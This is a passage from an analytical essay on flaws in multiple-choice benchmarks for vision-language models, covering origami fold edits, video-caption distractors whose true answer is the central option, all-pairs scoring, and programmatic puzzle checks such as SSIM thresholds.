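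Nine questions are in any case too few to estimate a model's ability. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest layer score, 66.7%, or six out of nine. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed share, *n* the number of questions and *z* = 1.96. For six out of nine it runs from about 35% to 88%. That includes the 50% expected from guessing and also scores that would suggest a fairly solid ability. A random guesser gets at least six of nine two-option questions right 25% of the time, and if three guessers take the test, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 58%. A model would need eight correct answers before luck became an unlikely explanation.

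The interval also assumes that the nine questions are independent. Several may come from the same folding sequence, where one unusual arrangement of layers could affect consecutive steps. If so, the real uncertainty would be larger.

The other two layer scores don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.1%, or 5.5 out of nine, and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B scored 50.0%, or 4.5 out of nine. Averaging over two runs would explain both, with 11 and 9 correct answers out of 18, but the paper doesn't describe any averaging. Two runs would not explain the scores on the other versions, because 43.4%, a score on the point version, matches no whole number out of 172 questions or 344 answers over two runs. Of the nine scores for point, type and layer edits, only the 66.7% corresponds to a whole number of questions. Repeated runs reduce the random variation in a model's answers, but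 the layer version still has only nine folds.

### Are type and layer edits easier to detect?

The three models scored 49.3–56.6% on type edits, where questions have two options, and 34.5–43.4% on point edits, where they have four. Guessing would score 50% and 25% respectively, so the models were close to chance on type edits and 9.5–18.4 percentage points above it on point edits. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models recognise changes of fold type and layers more easily than changes to the fold line. The raw scores support this, but the comparison between type and point edits reverses after correcting for chance.

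| Model | Point, raw | Point, corrected | Type, raw | Type, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.4% | 0.245 | 49.6% | −0.008 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.5% | 0.127 | 56.6% | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 35.2% | 0.136 | 49.3% | −0.014 |

The order reverses for the smallest and largest models, which did better than guessing on point edits but not on type edits. The 32B model's two corrected scores are nearly equal. If the correction formula's assumptions hold, the 8B model's score on point edits corresponds to 62.3% on a two-option test, well above its 49.6% on type edits.

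Guessing on 172 four-option questions has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, and even the lowest score on the point questions is 9.5 percentage points above chance. On 165 two-option questions the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, so the best score on the type questions, 6.6 percentage points above chance, could easily be luck. The layer scores are too uncertain to rank.

These results don't establish that models reason about fold lines better than fold types, because the point version may contain cues that the type version lacks, such as crooked flaps or a central option. Models may also fail on type edits because they can't decode the notation, since the prompt gives examples but no grammar. Adding only a sentence that explains the notation would distinguish this from a failure to simulate the fold.

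Even the 56.6% is only 0.2 points above what a model would score by always choosing the valley result. Of the 165 type questions, 93 have a valley fold as the correct answer and 72 a mountain fold, so this rule would score 56.4%. A model could follow the rule without understanding it, just by preferring pictures with a flap in front, because when all the layers move, a valley fold places the flap on the front of the paper and a mountain fold places it on the back. A model that could reliably identify valley folds would hardly need the rule, since it could read the fold type in the expression and answer every question.

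Agarwal and colleagues shuffle the order of the options, which does not correct for this preference. The simplest fix is to score mountain and valley questions separately and average the two accuracies. A solver that always picks valley would then average 50%, with 100% on one group and 0% on the other. Comparing the two accuracies would also show whether Qwen3-VL-32B had this preference. Dropping 21 valley questions would balance the set as well, but would leave only 144 questions.

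The results only partly support Agarwal and colleagues' description of the mixed version as even harder than the point version. The 8B model fell from 43.4% to 29.4%, but the 235B model lost only about one percentage point and the 32B model gained about one. The larger models' similar scores on the two versions make sense because each fold has only one opposite type and layer edits alone seldom pass the check, so a question that needs three different distractors has to get most of them by moving the fold line. The mixed version is therefore largely a second test of point edits, with other changes added to some of them.

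### What a better distinctness check would record

A distinctness check usually returns only yes or no. The program has already rendered every picture by then, so it could also save the distances between pictures with little extra computation. A question with four options has ten such distances, six between pairs of options and four between an option and the input. Researchers could use them to check whether the correct answer is usually the option nearest the input or the most central one, and whether models fail mainly when two options are nearly identical.

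*EgoExo-Next* (2026) does part of this for video questions that ask which image comes next. It uses two image encoders, CLIP and DINO, to find the option most similar to the last frame. Choosing that option with CLIP gave an average accuracy of 26.54%, against a chance level of 25%. The benchmark also breaks these results down by how many of the options show future states, which can reveal a shortcut that works on one kind of question but isn't visible in the average.

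For origami, distances measured on the sheet would be more useful than pixel counts. The program has the position of every corner after the fold, so it can record how far each flap has moved as a fraction of the sheet's width, which would not change if the picture were reframed. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025) takes a comparable approach to generated puzzles. Its checks reject a scene if the angles or depths of the options are too close together, if more than one answer is correct, or if important parts are hard to see.

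The limit on edit size should be set by testing what people can see. One could show viewers pairs of rendered folds, with edits of increasing size for each edit type, and ask whether the two pictures differ. The limit for each type would be the size at which, say, 95% of viewers notice the difference. Some pairs should be identical, to catch viewers who always answer "different". DiffSpot includes 500 identical pairs in its test of models, and GLM-4.6V-Flash reported a change in 24.2% of them.

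This would be more informative than only asking people to solve the finished questions, although that is worth doing too. Gao and colleagues had three people answer each of 50 questions per task and took the majority answer. *Spatial CAPTCHA* gave 70 puzzles to 60 people with a 30-second limit and counted a puzzle as solved if at least two people got it right. That is a weak standard if many people saw each puzzle, since two correct answers can come from guessing. The paper also reports the human score for the benchmark as 99.8% in one table and 89.5% in another. Agarwal and colleagues report no human scores for Task 2c, so it is unclear how many of its questions a careful person could answer.

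The same pairs would show whether each model can see the differences it has to reason about. Gao and colleagues separated perception from reasoning in a related way, using questions about falling, sliding and colliding objects. They kept only the cases in which all the models had answered the relevant questions about the starting scene correctly, then measured how well the models predicted the outcome. Accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +4.0 percentage points, so misreading the starting scene explained few of the errors. Origami may be different, because its options can differ by only a thin strip at the edge of a flap.

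Benchmark developers should report rejection counts by edit type and by reason (impossible fold, duplicate, match with the input or the correct state, or too small a change). Zhang and colleagues report some of this for DiffSpot. Their last filters removed 475 pairs, and the paper lists four causes, including 190 edits that pushed an element out of view and 30 pages with missing fonts. It does not show how many edits of each type the earlier pixel check rejected. The fixed quota of 100 pairs for each edit type and size at least keeps large, easy edits from outnumbering small ones, as long as enough small edits pass the checks.

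Comparisons between edit types also need the same folds and the same number of options. Based on the retention figures, the mix, point and type versions together skipped at most ten of the 173 folds, so at least 163 appear in all three. Keeping one randomly chosen distractor from each point question would make the point version a two-option test with the same chance level as the type version. The layer version shares at most nine folds with the others, which is too few to rank it against them.

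## Video captions: the correct answer as the centre of its own distractors

Editing the correct answer to make distractors can leave it as the central option, the one most similar to the others. Agarwal and colleagues did not test for this risk in OrigamiBench. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) did in *TemporalBench*, using captions of short videos. They found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, usually picked the true caption without seeing the video, largely because that caption was the central one.

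TemporalBench measures whether models can follow the details of an action, such as which hand holds the knife or how many slices it cuts. Cai and colleagues collected 2,179 clips of at most 20 seconds from seven existing video collections. For most clips, paid annotators wrote a description, which the researchers corrected and extended. The captions average 42 words. Three language models, including GPT-4o, generated false versions by replacing a word or phrase or by reversing the order of two events, and the researchers reviewed them. This produced 9,867 false captions, about 4.5 per clip. About a fifth of them reverse two events. Most of the others change the action itself, its direction, or the hand or tool that performs it.

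### Counting the differences

In an invented example, the true caption reads "The right hand cuts three slices and pushes them to the left." Three near-miss distractors each change a different detail. The distance between two captions is the number of details on which they differ.

| Option | Hand | Slices | Pushed to | Distances to the other options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | right | three | left | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
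| B | left | three | left | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| C | right | two | left | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| D | right | three | right | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |

B and C are each one change away from A but two changes away from each other, because B has the wrong hand and C has the wrong number. A therefore has the lowest total number of changes from the other captions. A solver can also find A by taking a majority vote on each detail. Three of the four captions mention the right hand, three mention three slices, and three have the slices going left.

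With *M* distractors that each change a different detail, the totals are

$$\text{correct option: } M \qquad\qquad \text{each distractor: } 1 + 2(M-1) = 2M - 1$$

The gap is *M* − 1, so extra distractors make the correct option stand out more. The gap is zero only when there is one distractor.

Real option sets are less regular. If two distractors change the same detail, say to two slices and to four, they are only one change apart, and each differs from the other options by a total of 4 changes. If all three change the number of slices, every total is 3 and no option is central by this count, although a solver might still favour a number in the middle of the range.

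The pattern also appears when people write the distractors. *Multiple-Choice Answers* reprints options from a 1998 high school graduation test in Ohio. One set, for a question asking for 7 grams in kilograms, is 7000 kg, 0.0007 kg, 0.007 kg and 2 kg. The correct answer is 0.007 kg, and two of the distractors look like errors made in calculating it: multiplying by 1,000 instead of dividing gives 7000, and misplacing the decimal point gives 0.0007.

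### Moving the centre to a false caption

A language model might also pick the true caption without the video because the caption was in its training data or because the edits describe unlikely events. An options-only score can't distinguish these explanations from centrality, because in a standard set the true caption is also the central one.

Cai and colleagues separated them by rebuilding the distractors. They kept the true caption and one false caption, and replaced the other two distractors with edits of the false one. In the slicing example, this would mean keeping A and B and adding two captions that each have the wrong hand and one further mistake. B would then have a total of 3, while A and the two new distractors would each have 5.

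| Choices of GPT-4o without the video | True caption | False caption present in both sets | Other two distractors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors edited from the true caption | 83.3% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Two distractors edited from the false caption | 17.7% | 66.4% | 15.9% |

(The body of the paper gives 6.4% as the true caption's share in the rebuilt sets. According to its table of results, that is the false caption's share in the standard sets, and the correct figure is 17.7%.)

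GPT-4o chose the false caption 60 percentage points more often in one kind of set than in the other, although both captions kept the same wording. Memory or plausibility should therefore have favoured the true caption as much as before. When Cai and colleagues changed the suspected cue, GPT-4o's choices changed too, which is much better evidence of a cause than a high blind score. They do not report the number of sets, but even with only 100, the standard error of the 66.4% would be about five percentage points.

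The rebuilt sets also differ in that their two new distractors have been through two rounds of editing and may read less naturally. That could make GPT-4o avoid them, but it wouldn't explain why it preferred the false caption to the true one.

Something about the true caption besides its centrality also led GPT-4o to choose it. In the rebuilt sets, the true caption and the two new distractors have the same total distance, so distance gives no reason to prefer any of the three. GPT-4o still chose the true caption 17.7% of the time, roughly twice as often as either new distractor (about 8% each).

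Cai and colleagues ran this comparison only without the video, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o relies on the centre when it can watch the clip. Repeating it with the video would answer that question. A model that relies on the video should do at least as well on the rebuilt sets, since two of their distractors contain two mistakes instead of one. If its accuracy falls, the centre is influencing its choices.

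### The same clue in tests for people

Cai and colleagues write that people also use such cues to beat chance on multiple-choice questions, and they cite Furman and Wang's *Similarity Effect and Optimal Control of Multiple-Choice Decision Making* (2008). That paper doesn't support the claim. It describes a computer simulation of neurons, which Furman and Wang compared with data from monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. Similarity affects the speed and accuracy of the simulated choices because neighbouring directions activate overlapping groups of neurons. In the four-choice trials, the targets are evenly spaced around a circle, so none is central.

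*Convergence principles* (White and Zammarelli, 1981) is a much better precedent. It proposes that the answer options in some common intelligence tests contain enough information to identify the correct answer without the question. It uses set theory to state three principles for deducing the answer, applies them to two tests, and reports an experiment that supports the idea.

NCCPA's *Test WiseCluesHandout* (2021), a warning to question writers from the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, lists "convergence" among the clues that help people guess. The correct answer tends to be the option containing the terms repeated most often across all the options. This is the majority vote from the slicing example.

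The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States has a rule that could help avoid the problem. Test-takers should usually be able to work out the answer from the question with the options covered. They can't do this with "Which caption matches the video?", because a video has countless true descriptions. They can with "How many slices does the person cut?", and its options differ in only one detail. The disadvantage is that the question reveals what to look for, whereas choosing between long captions also tests whether the model notices the relevant detail.

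### Multiple Binary Accuracy

Cai and colleagues' remedy is to show the model only two captions at a time. A clip with *M* false captions produces *M* separate questions, each pairing the true caption with one false one. The model gets credit for the clip only if it answers all of them correctly, a score they call Multiple Binary Accuracy. Neither caption in a pair can be the central one, because the distance between them is the same in both directions.

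A random guesser succeeds with probability (1/2)^*M*, instead of 1/(*M* + 1) on a single question with all the options.

| False captions | Chance on one question with all options | Chance of getting every pair right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 3.1% |

The paper's argument requires (1/2)^*M* to be less than 1/(*M* + 1), which is true for every *M* above 1. The paper prints the inequality backwards, as (1/2)^*M* > 1/(*M* + 1) for every *M* above 2.

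A model has to see each pair separately. The true caption appears in all *M* pairs for a clip and each false caption in only one, so a model that saw the pairs together could pick the caption that repeats. A model trained on part of the benchmark could use the same shortcut if pairs about the same clip were in both the training and test sets.

Multiple Binary Accuracy does not remove the other cues. Without video, GPT-4o scored 26.5% on TemporalBench, against a chance level of 9.5%. That is almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with the video (26.6%) and higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (23.6%). GPT-4o reached 38.5% with 16 frames from each clip, and people reached 67.9%.

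Cai and colleagues also made a version with videos of up to 20 minutes, in which each option joins the captions of several clips and each distractor contains one false caption. On this version, GPT-4o scored 28.2% from text alone, higher than any other model scored with the video. GPT-4o did slightly worse with one, two or four frames than with none, and its best score was 32.7%, with 64 frames.

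GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since it helped write the false captions and might recognise its own edits. The other text-only models scored lower, between 10.4% and 18.7% on the short clips. Cai and colleagues conclude that language bias is low, but they exclude GPT-4o from that conclusion. This exclusion matters because newer models may pick up the same cues.

The remaining cues seem to depend on what the edit changes. In single pairs without the video, GPT-4o was right 73.7% of the time when the false caption changed the type of action, but only 59.8% when it changed the number of repetitions. It is easier to guess what someone does with a knife than how many times they do it. Adding sixteen frames of the video raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the miscellaneous edits, but by only 5 to 8 points on each of the seven kinds of edit that concern actions, motion or order, which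 the benchmark was mainly designed to test.

### A stricter score is not evidence of a shortcut

GPT-4o falls from 75.7% to 38.5% under the new score because that score requires several correct answers in a row. Cai and colleagues present the fall as an illustration of what the new score reveals, but the 75.7% is already GPT-4o's accuracy on single pairs, where there is no central option to exploit.

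A simple calculation shows this. If a solver answers each pair correctly with probability *p*, and the pairs are independent, it gets all *M* right with probability *p*^*M*. The benchmark's chance level of 9.5% corresponds to an *M* of about 3.4. (The average number of false captions is higher, about 4.5, but clips with few of them contribute most of the lucky successes.) Using 3.4 for every solver gives these predictions:

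| Solver | Accuracy on single pairs | Predicted share of clips with every pair right | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.7% | 69.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, 16 frames | 75.7% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o, no video | 67.7% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with video | 67.5% | 26.3% | 26.6% |

The predictions are within about a point of the reported scores. People lose 22 points under the stricter rule, and nobody would take that as a sign that they had been exploiting the options. The close fit also means that, for these solvers, Multiple Binary Accuracy adds very little information to single-pair accuracy. It mainly spreads scores over a wider range, which can make differences between strong models easier to see, but reporting both numbers takes no extra work.

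To estimate how much the centre contributes, one should compare text-only scores with and without it. GPT-4o's 67.7% on single pairs means that it chose the true caption about 2.1 times as often as the false one, close to the ratio of 2.2 in the rebuilt sets. If that preference carried over to four options with no centre, GPT-4o would pick the true caption with probability

$$\frac{2.1}{2.1 + 1 + 1 + 1} \approx 41\%$$

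The model picked the correct caption 83.3% of the time in the standard sets. By this rough estimate, the other cues raised its accuracy from 25% to 41%, and the central position then doubled it. The estimate assumes that the standard sets are typical of the whole benchmark and that the model's preference between two captions stays the same when others are present.

### Repairs that keep four options

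Asking about pairs multiplies the number of questions. A designer who wants to keep a single question with four options can instead choose two details and use all four combinations of their values. In the slicing example, the options could combine the right or left hand with two or three slices.

| Option | Hand | Slices | Distances to the other options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | right | three | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
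| B | left | three | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| C | right | two | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| D | left | two | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |

Every total is 4 and each value appears in exactly two options, so neither the totals nor a majority vote can identify the answer. However, partial knowledge helps more with this design. A model that can identify only which hand holds the knife can rule out two options and be right half the time. With three single-detail distractors, the same observation rules out one option and leaves a one-in-three guess, provided the model doesn't use the centre. The balanced question also tests two details instead of three.

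Three details can fit into four balanced options if every pair of captions differs in exactly two of them:

- right hand, three slices, pushed left
- right hand, two slices, pushed right
- left hand, three slices, pushed right
- left hand, two slices, pushed left

Each total is now 6. But every distractor contains two mistakes, so they are no longer near misses, and a model needs to get only two of the three details right to find the answer.

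Another possible repair, based on Cai and colleagues' rebuilt sets, works even when the details don't combine neatly. The designer could build a quarter of the sets around the true caption and the rest around a false one. If every set were built around a false caption, a solver could discard the central option. With the mix, a solver that always picks the centre would be right on 25% of the questions. One that avoids the centre and guesses among the other three options would also be right on 25%, because the true caption is among those three in three-quarters of the sets and the solver finds it a third of the time. The designer would need to check the second round of edits, because changing "two slices" back to "three slices" could produce a second copy of the true caption.

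None of these designs stops a model from choosing the caption that sounds most likely. Preventing this requires changing the video as well as the text. In *ViTAL-X*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) join two clips in both orders and write a caption for each order. If a test shows both videos with the same two captions, each caption is right once and wrong once. A model that ignores the video will therefore average 50%, even if one caption sounds more likely.

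For training, Sethuraman and colleagues also join three clips in all six possible orders. If the six captions were used as answer options, none would be the centre, because each order is 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 swaps of neighbouring events away from the other five, a total of 9. Reordering clips suits questions about order, but it is harder to apply to other details, because few recordings have a second version with the other hand or one slice fewer. For those details, they edit only the text, for instance replacing "stirs" with "pours".

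### What later benchmarks do

*PerceptionLM* (2025) adopts the all-pairs score for the fine-grained questions in its video benchmark. Each video has three independent two-option questions, and the model must answer all three correctly, so chance is 12.5%. The stated reasons are to set a higher bar and to counter the bias in multiple-choice questions.

Other designers still prefer four options. *MESH* (2025), which tests whether models report things that are not in a video, uses both binary questions and questions with one true option and three false ones. It argues that the four-option format is more efficient to run, less ambiguous for subtle actions and better at telling models apart. Its binary questions ask for a yes or no, which introduces a different bias because some models answer yes too readily. *MESH* also balances correct answers across the answer letters, but that would not stop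 a correct answer from being at the centre of its distractors.

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on how common the cue is. It applies five simple rules to the text of six video benchmarks, without using any AI model. One rule picks the option that shares the most words and short phrases with the other options, as a way to find the central option. Another picks the option that shares the least. The rest use option length or overlap with the question.

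For each benchmark, Piercy and colleagues report only the best of the five rules. Its margin over chance ranged from 2.9 percentage points on QBench-Video to 9.7 on EgoSchema, which has five options per question. They do not say which rule was best on each benchmark, so these margins are upper limits for the central-option rule. The smaller margins may be partly luck. On the 454 questions of Perception Test, for example, the best rule was 4.1 points above chance, less than two standard errors, and picking the best of five rules makes such a margin more likely. The margin on EgoSchema is too large to be explained by luck.

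In all six benchmarks, the option that shares the most wording with the others is at most a weak cue to the correct answer. This is consistent with the TemporalBench result, because the cue should be strong when the designer makes all the distractors by editing one caption, and much weaker when each distractor is a separate answer to the question. The same reasoning applies to picture puzzles whose distractors each break one rule.

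Models would keep most of their ability to answer without the video even if the correct answer were no longer the centre of its distractors. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 47.6% on EgoSchema without the video, 27.6 points above chance and well above the best simple rule. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that leading models can answer 40–60% of the questions in video benchmarks from the text alone.

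Piercy and colleagues also tried hiding the options while an AI agent searched the video and revealing them only when it had to answer. The scores stayed within 3.4 points of those with the options visible throughout. Hiding the options keeps them from guiding the search, but the agent still sees all of them when it chooses, so a central option would still stand out. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that such cues remain.

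Removing the options would eliminate the centre cue, but free-form answers need marking. Piercy and colleagues had two language models judge the same set of answers, and the shares they accepted differed by as much as 11.9 percentage points. Two-option questions don't need a judge, which is a good reason to use them even though other cues remain.

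## Programmatic puzzles: distractors that break exactly one rule

When a program both generates a puzzle and checks the solution, free answers need no judge. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) uses such programs to test models on the same puzzles in two ways. In the generative track, the model draws the solution. In the multiple-choice track, it sees the puzzle and must pick the correct solution from five pictures, so chance is 20%. The benchmark has ten tasks with 600 puzzles each, split evenly into easy, medium and hard, and its pictures contain almost no text.

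The program makes four distractors, each of which breaks one rule that the correct solution follows. Medeiros argues that such near misses look plausible, which makes them hard to dismiss, and that they show what a model overlooks. If a model often picks maze paths that cross a wall but never picks paths with a gap, it probably isn't checking the walls. The released files record which rule each distractor breaks, so researchers can look for such patterns. They would have to allow for how often each fault appears. An easy maze has only one layer, for example, so no distractor can jump between layers.

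Medeiros also claims that near misses prevent shortcuts. The paper reports no results for models or people and no options-only test, so the only evidence on this claim is how the distractors are made.

| Task | What a distractor gets wrong | What is enough to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | crosses a wall, changes layer without a portal, has a gap or ends at the wrong exit | following each drawn path |
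| Pattern grid | shape, colour, rotation or number of shapes | comparing the options with each other |
| Cellular automaton: predict the grid | one cell, the number of steps or the rule | simulating a few cells |
| Cellular automaton: find the rule | part of the rule table | running each table forward |
| Logic grid | a clue or the placement of symbols | checking each grid against the clues |
| Graph colouring | matching neighbours, a missing colour or the wrong number of colours | comparing neighbours and counting colours |
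| Same graph or not; knotted or not | the answer itself | finding the answer that appears once |
| Silhouette of a solid | direction, a missing or extra part, or mirroring | checking the cells where options differ |
| Solid from three views | depth, a missing face, extra volume or rotation | projecting each option back |

### Checking a solution instead of finding one

In the maze task, each option shows the maze with a blue path on it. A solver can follow each path and reject it at the first wall or gap, without searching for a route. A solver can also just check the options in the graph colouring task, which is to colour the nodes of a network so that no two connected nodes match. The hard puzzles have 20 nodes and three colours, which allows 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, colourings. But a planar network of 20 nodes has at most 54 connections, so checking all five options takes at most 270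 comparisons.

Medeiros presents the multiple-choice track as a test of recognising solutions and the generative track as a test of constructing them. Checking the options is a legitimate way to recognise a solution, and it becomes a shortcut only if someone takes the score as evidence that a model can find its way through a maze. An options-only test would be little help here because every option redraws the maze, so the model would still see almost all of the puzzle.

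The cellular automaton tasks require some real simulation, but much less than their settings suggest. A cellular automaton is a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The hard puzzles ask for a 32 by 32 grid after five steps, which takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 cell updates. A solver with options can look for a cell on which they disagree and work out only that cell. This takes

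$$81 + 49 + 25 + 9 + 1 = 165 \text{ updates},$$

because the cell depends on a block of neighbours that grows with each step back in time. Each disputed cell rules out at least one option, so four cells are always enough. That is at most 660 updates, or 13% of the full simulation.

The inverse task shows the starting grid and the final grid and asks for the rule. Medeiros calls it strictly harder than prediction, which is plausible when the model has to produce the rule table itself. But when the model chooses among five tables, it can run each one forward and compare the result with the final grid, which reduces the task to prediction. A question can also have more than one correct answer. If some entry in the table never applies during the steps shown, a distractor that changes only that entry produces the same final grid. Medeiros describes a uniqueness check for the logic grids but none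 for this task.

### Four of five tiles agree

The pattern task follows Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test. The model receives a three-by-three grid of tiles with the bottom-right tile missing. Each tile contains one to four copies of a shape, and rules determine how the shape, colour, size, rotation and number change across the grid. The four kinds of distractor change the shape, colour, rotation or number. The generator cycles through these kinds, so each should appear once.

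Suppose the correct tile has two upright red triangles. The distractors might then have two red arrows, two blue triangles, two red triangles on their sides, and three upright red triangles. Four of the five options agree on each attribute, so the shortcut from the video captions works here too, and a majority vote on each attribute finds the correct tile every time with the puzzle hidden.

A balanced set of options, like the one for the captions, would tie the vote here too. For example, eight tiles could show every combination of two values for each of three attributes.

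No distractor changes the size, so a model never has to work out a rule about size. This matters most on the easy puzzles, which have a single rule. If that rule is about size, every option obeys it.

Another weakness of the puzzles is that the missing tile can be a copy of a visible one, regardless of the answer options. On the easy and medium levels, the column alone determines each changing attribute, so the missing tile matches the one directly above it if attributes without a rule stay constant. On the hard level, an attribute depends on the remainder when row plus column is divided by three. The remainder is zero for both the missing tile (3 + 3 = 6) and the middle tile of the top row (1 + 2 = 3), so the answer is a copy of the top-row tile. Noticing the repetition is a fair way to solve the puzzle, but it is much simpler than combining three abstract rules.

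### Yes-or-no questions with five options

Two tasks have only two possible answers, which the model gives as a green or red badge. One asks whether two networks have the same structure, and the other asks whether a loop of string is really knotted. For both tasks, Medeiros lists only one kind of distractor, the opposite answer, but also states that every puzzle has exactly four distractors.

The paper does not explain how the generator makes four distractor pictures from one wrong answer. If all four show the opposite badge, the correct badge is the only one of its colour, so a solver can pick it without looking at the puzzle, even if the four wrong badges differ slightly. If the generator adds other kinds of picture, the list of distractor types is incomplete. The simplest fix is to offer two options, though this raises chance accuracy to 50%.

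In the worst case, a solver that never sees a puzzle gets 100% on these two tasks and on the pattern task. If it guesses on the other seven, its average over the ten tasks is (3 × 100% + 7 × 20%) / 10 = 44%, more than twice the chance level. To do this, a model would need to notice, or learn from examples, that the right choice is the most typical option in the pattern task but the least typical one in the yes-or-no tasks.

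### Drawing the answer

The generative track removes every cue that comes from the options. For a maze, the program finds the blue pixels in the model's drawing and converts them into a list of grid cells. It accepts any path that begins and ends in the right places, stays off the walls and has no gaps. *Uni-MMMU* (2025) also uses a program to read maze drawings, but it requires a picture after every move, which could show where a solution goes wrong.

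Medeiros proposes measuring how much better a model recognises solutions than constructs them by subtracting its generative score from its multiple-choice score. This difference needs a correction for chance. A model that guesses gets 20% on multiple-choice mazes and almost 0% on drawn ones, a gap of about 20 points. On the yes-or-no tasks, drawing a badge at random is right half the time, so the same model has a gap of −30 points.

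Even after correction, cues in the options, the difference between checking and solving, and the difficulty of drawing all contribute to the gap. The effect of drawing can be large. In *GenPuzzle*, Zhao, Song and Wang (2026) asked three image generators to draw the solutions to 2,005 visual puzzles. The best, Seedream 5.0 Pro, scored 40.57 out of 100 overall and 96.15 on four-by-four Sudoku, but the generators did especially badly on mazes and matchstick puzzles. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model may solve a puzzle correctly and still draw the solution wrongly.

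Models that work in text do much better on at least some mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze pictures and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%, both by translating the picture into a grid of text and trying paths one after another. The mazes and models differ from those in GenPuzzle, so the scores do not measure how much drawing hurts performance. They do suggest a useful third condition for TACIT, in which the model lists the cells of its path. Comparing the score for listing with the score for drawing would show the effect of drawing, and comparing it with the multiple-choice score would show the effect of having options. The maze results also weaken Medeiros's argument that puzzles without words measure visual reasoning and not language, since a model can put the puzzle into words itself.

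### What a similarity of 0.99999 allows

For two tasks, the program compares the drawing with one stored picture using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 only for identical images. The pattern task requires a score of at least 0.997, and the task of drawing a solid from three views requires 0.99999. Medeiros intends the 0.997 threshold to tolerate small rendering differences while catching any wrong attribute.

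*Understanding SSIM* (2020) sets out the standard formula, which compares small patches of two images *A* and *B*:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)}$$

Here *μ* is the average brightness of a patch, *σ*² its variance and *σ*<sub>AB</sub> the covariance of the two patches. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the usual constants are *C*₁ = 6.5 and *C*₂ = 58.5. The final score is the average over all patches.

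Most of a puzzle picture is flat colour, where the stored image has no variance. If the drawing has the right average brightness but some noise, the formula reduces to *C*₂ / (*σ*<sub>B</sub>² + *C*₂). To reach 0.997, the noise variance must stay below about 0.18, so a drawing would fail if slightly more than one pixel in six were a single brightness level too light or too dark, which nobody could see. For 0.99999, the limit is about one pixel in 1,700. A perfectly even background can also miss 0.99999. If its white is 253 instead of 255, it scores 0.99997.

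An exact copy from the same drawing program would pass, but image generators rarely produce perfectly flat colour. A low score on these two tasks could therefore mean that the model drew the right answer with noise too faint to see. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) reports that common implementations of the index differ in their design, so the exact limits depend on the software.

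SSIM can also score a wrong answer too highly. Many programs convert images to grey before computing it, and *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of visibly different colours that still score about 0.99. If a wrongly coloured shape covers a fifth of the tile and the rest is perfect, the average is roughly 1 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.998, which passes the pattern task. Whether this can happen in TACIT depends on its palette and on how it handles colour, which Medeiros does not specify.

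At the medium and hard levels of the task with solids, Medeiros deliberately includes cases where several solids fit the same three views, but the program accepts only the stored one. A better check would read the solid from the drawing and compare its three views with those in the puzzle. For the pattern task, the program could read the five attributes. TACIT already reads colours at the centres of cells or nodes in six other tasks, which makes those tasks much less sensitive to noise.

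### Validating whole scenes

TACIT's one-rule principle applies to each distractor separately, but the worst cues come from the set as a whole. *Spatial CAPTCHA*, which generates human-verification puzzles and rejects scenes with ambiguous angles, depths or visibility, partly checks the set. It builds a three-dimensional scene, then creates the distractors and runs its checks before drawing the final pictures. It computes the answer from the geometry, so a rendering flaw cannot change the answer key.

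Some of its distractors are also safer by design. One task asks what a figure in the scene would see, and the distractors are views from other positions in that scene. The options aren't edited copies of one another, so nothing in their construction makes the correct one central. Mirror-image distractors are riskier. If the task is to find a rotated copy of a shape and all the distractors are rotated mirror images, the correct option is the only one that doesn't match the others. A solver could find it by comparing the options alone, although this still requires mental rotation.

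*Spatial CAPTCHA* claims that its distractors make spatial reasoning necessary, but it gives no numerical margins and reports no options-only test. The best of the ten models it tested, o4-mini, scored 31.0%, against 21.4% for random guessing, so those models cannot have gained much from any cue. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-DISE*, generated similar puzzles and had people check that each one had a unique answer and clear pictures and was not a duplicate. Those checks would not catch a correct option that stands out from its distractors.

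In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues directly. Each of their 1,000 questions shows four views of a room, one of them rendered after a change such as moving a chair or swapping two objects. The model must find the view that contradicts the other three. Because the correct option is the odd one out by definition, it could also stand out visually, allowing a model to pick it by appearance alone.

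The researchers reviewed more than 10,000 candidate questions and turned the faults they found into rules for the generator:

- When too few views supported the answer, they required clear evidence in the changed view and at least two others.
- When edits were barely visible, they set minimum sizes. The edited region must cover at least 0.25% of the changed view.
- When a view was disorienting, they required landmarks that tie it to the room.
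- When objects floated or overlapped, they tightened the rules for placing them.

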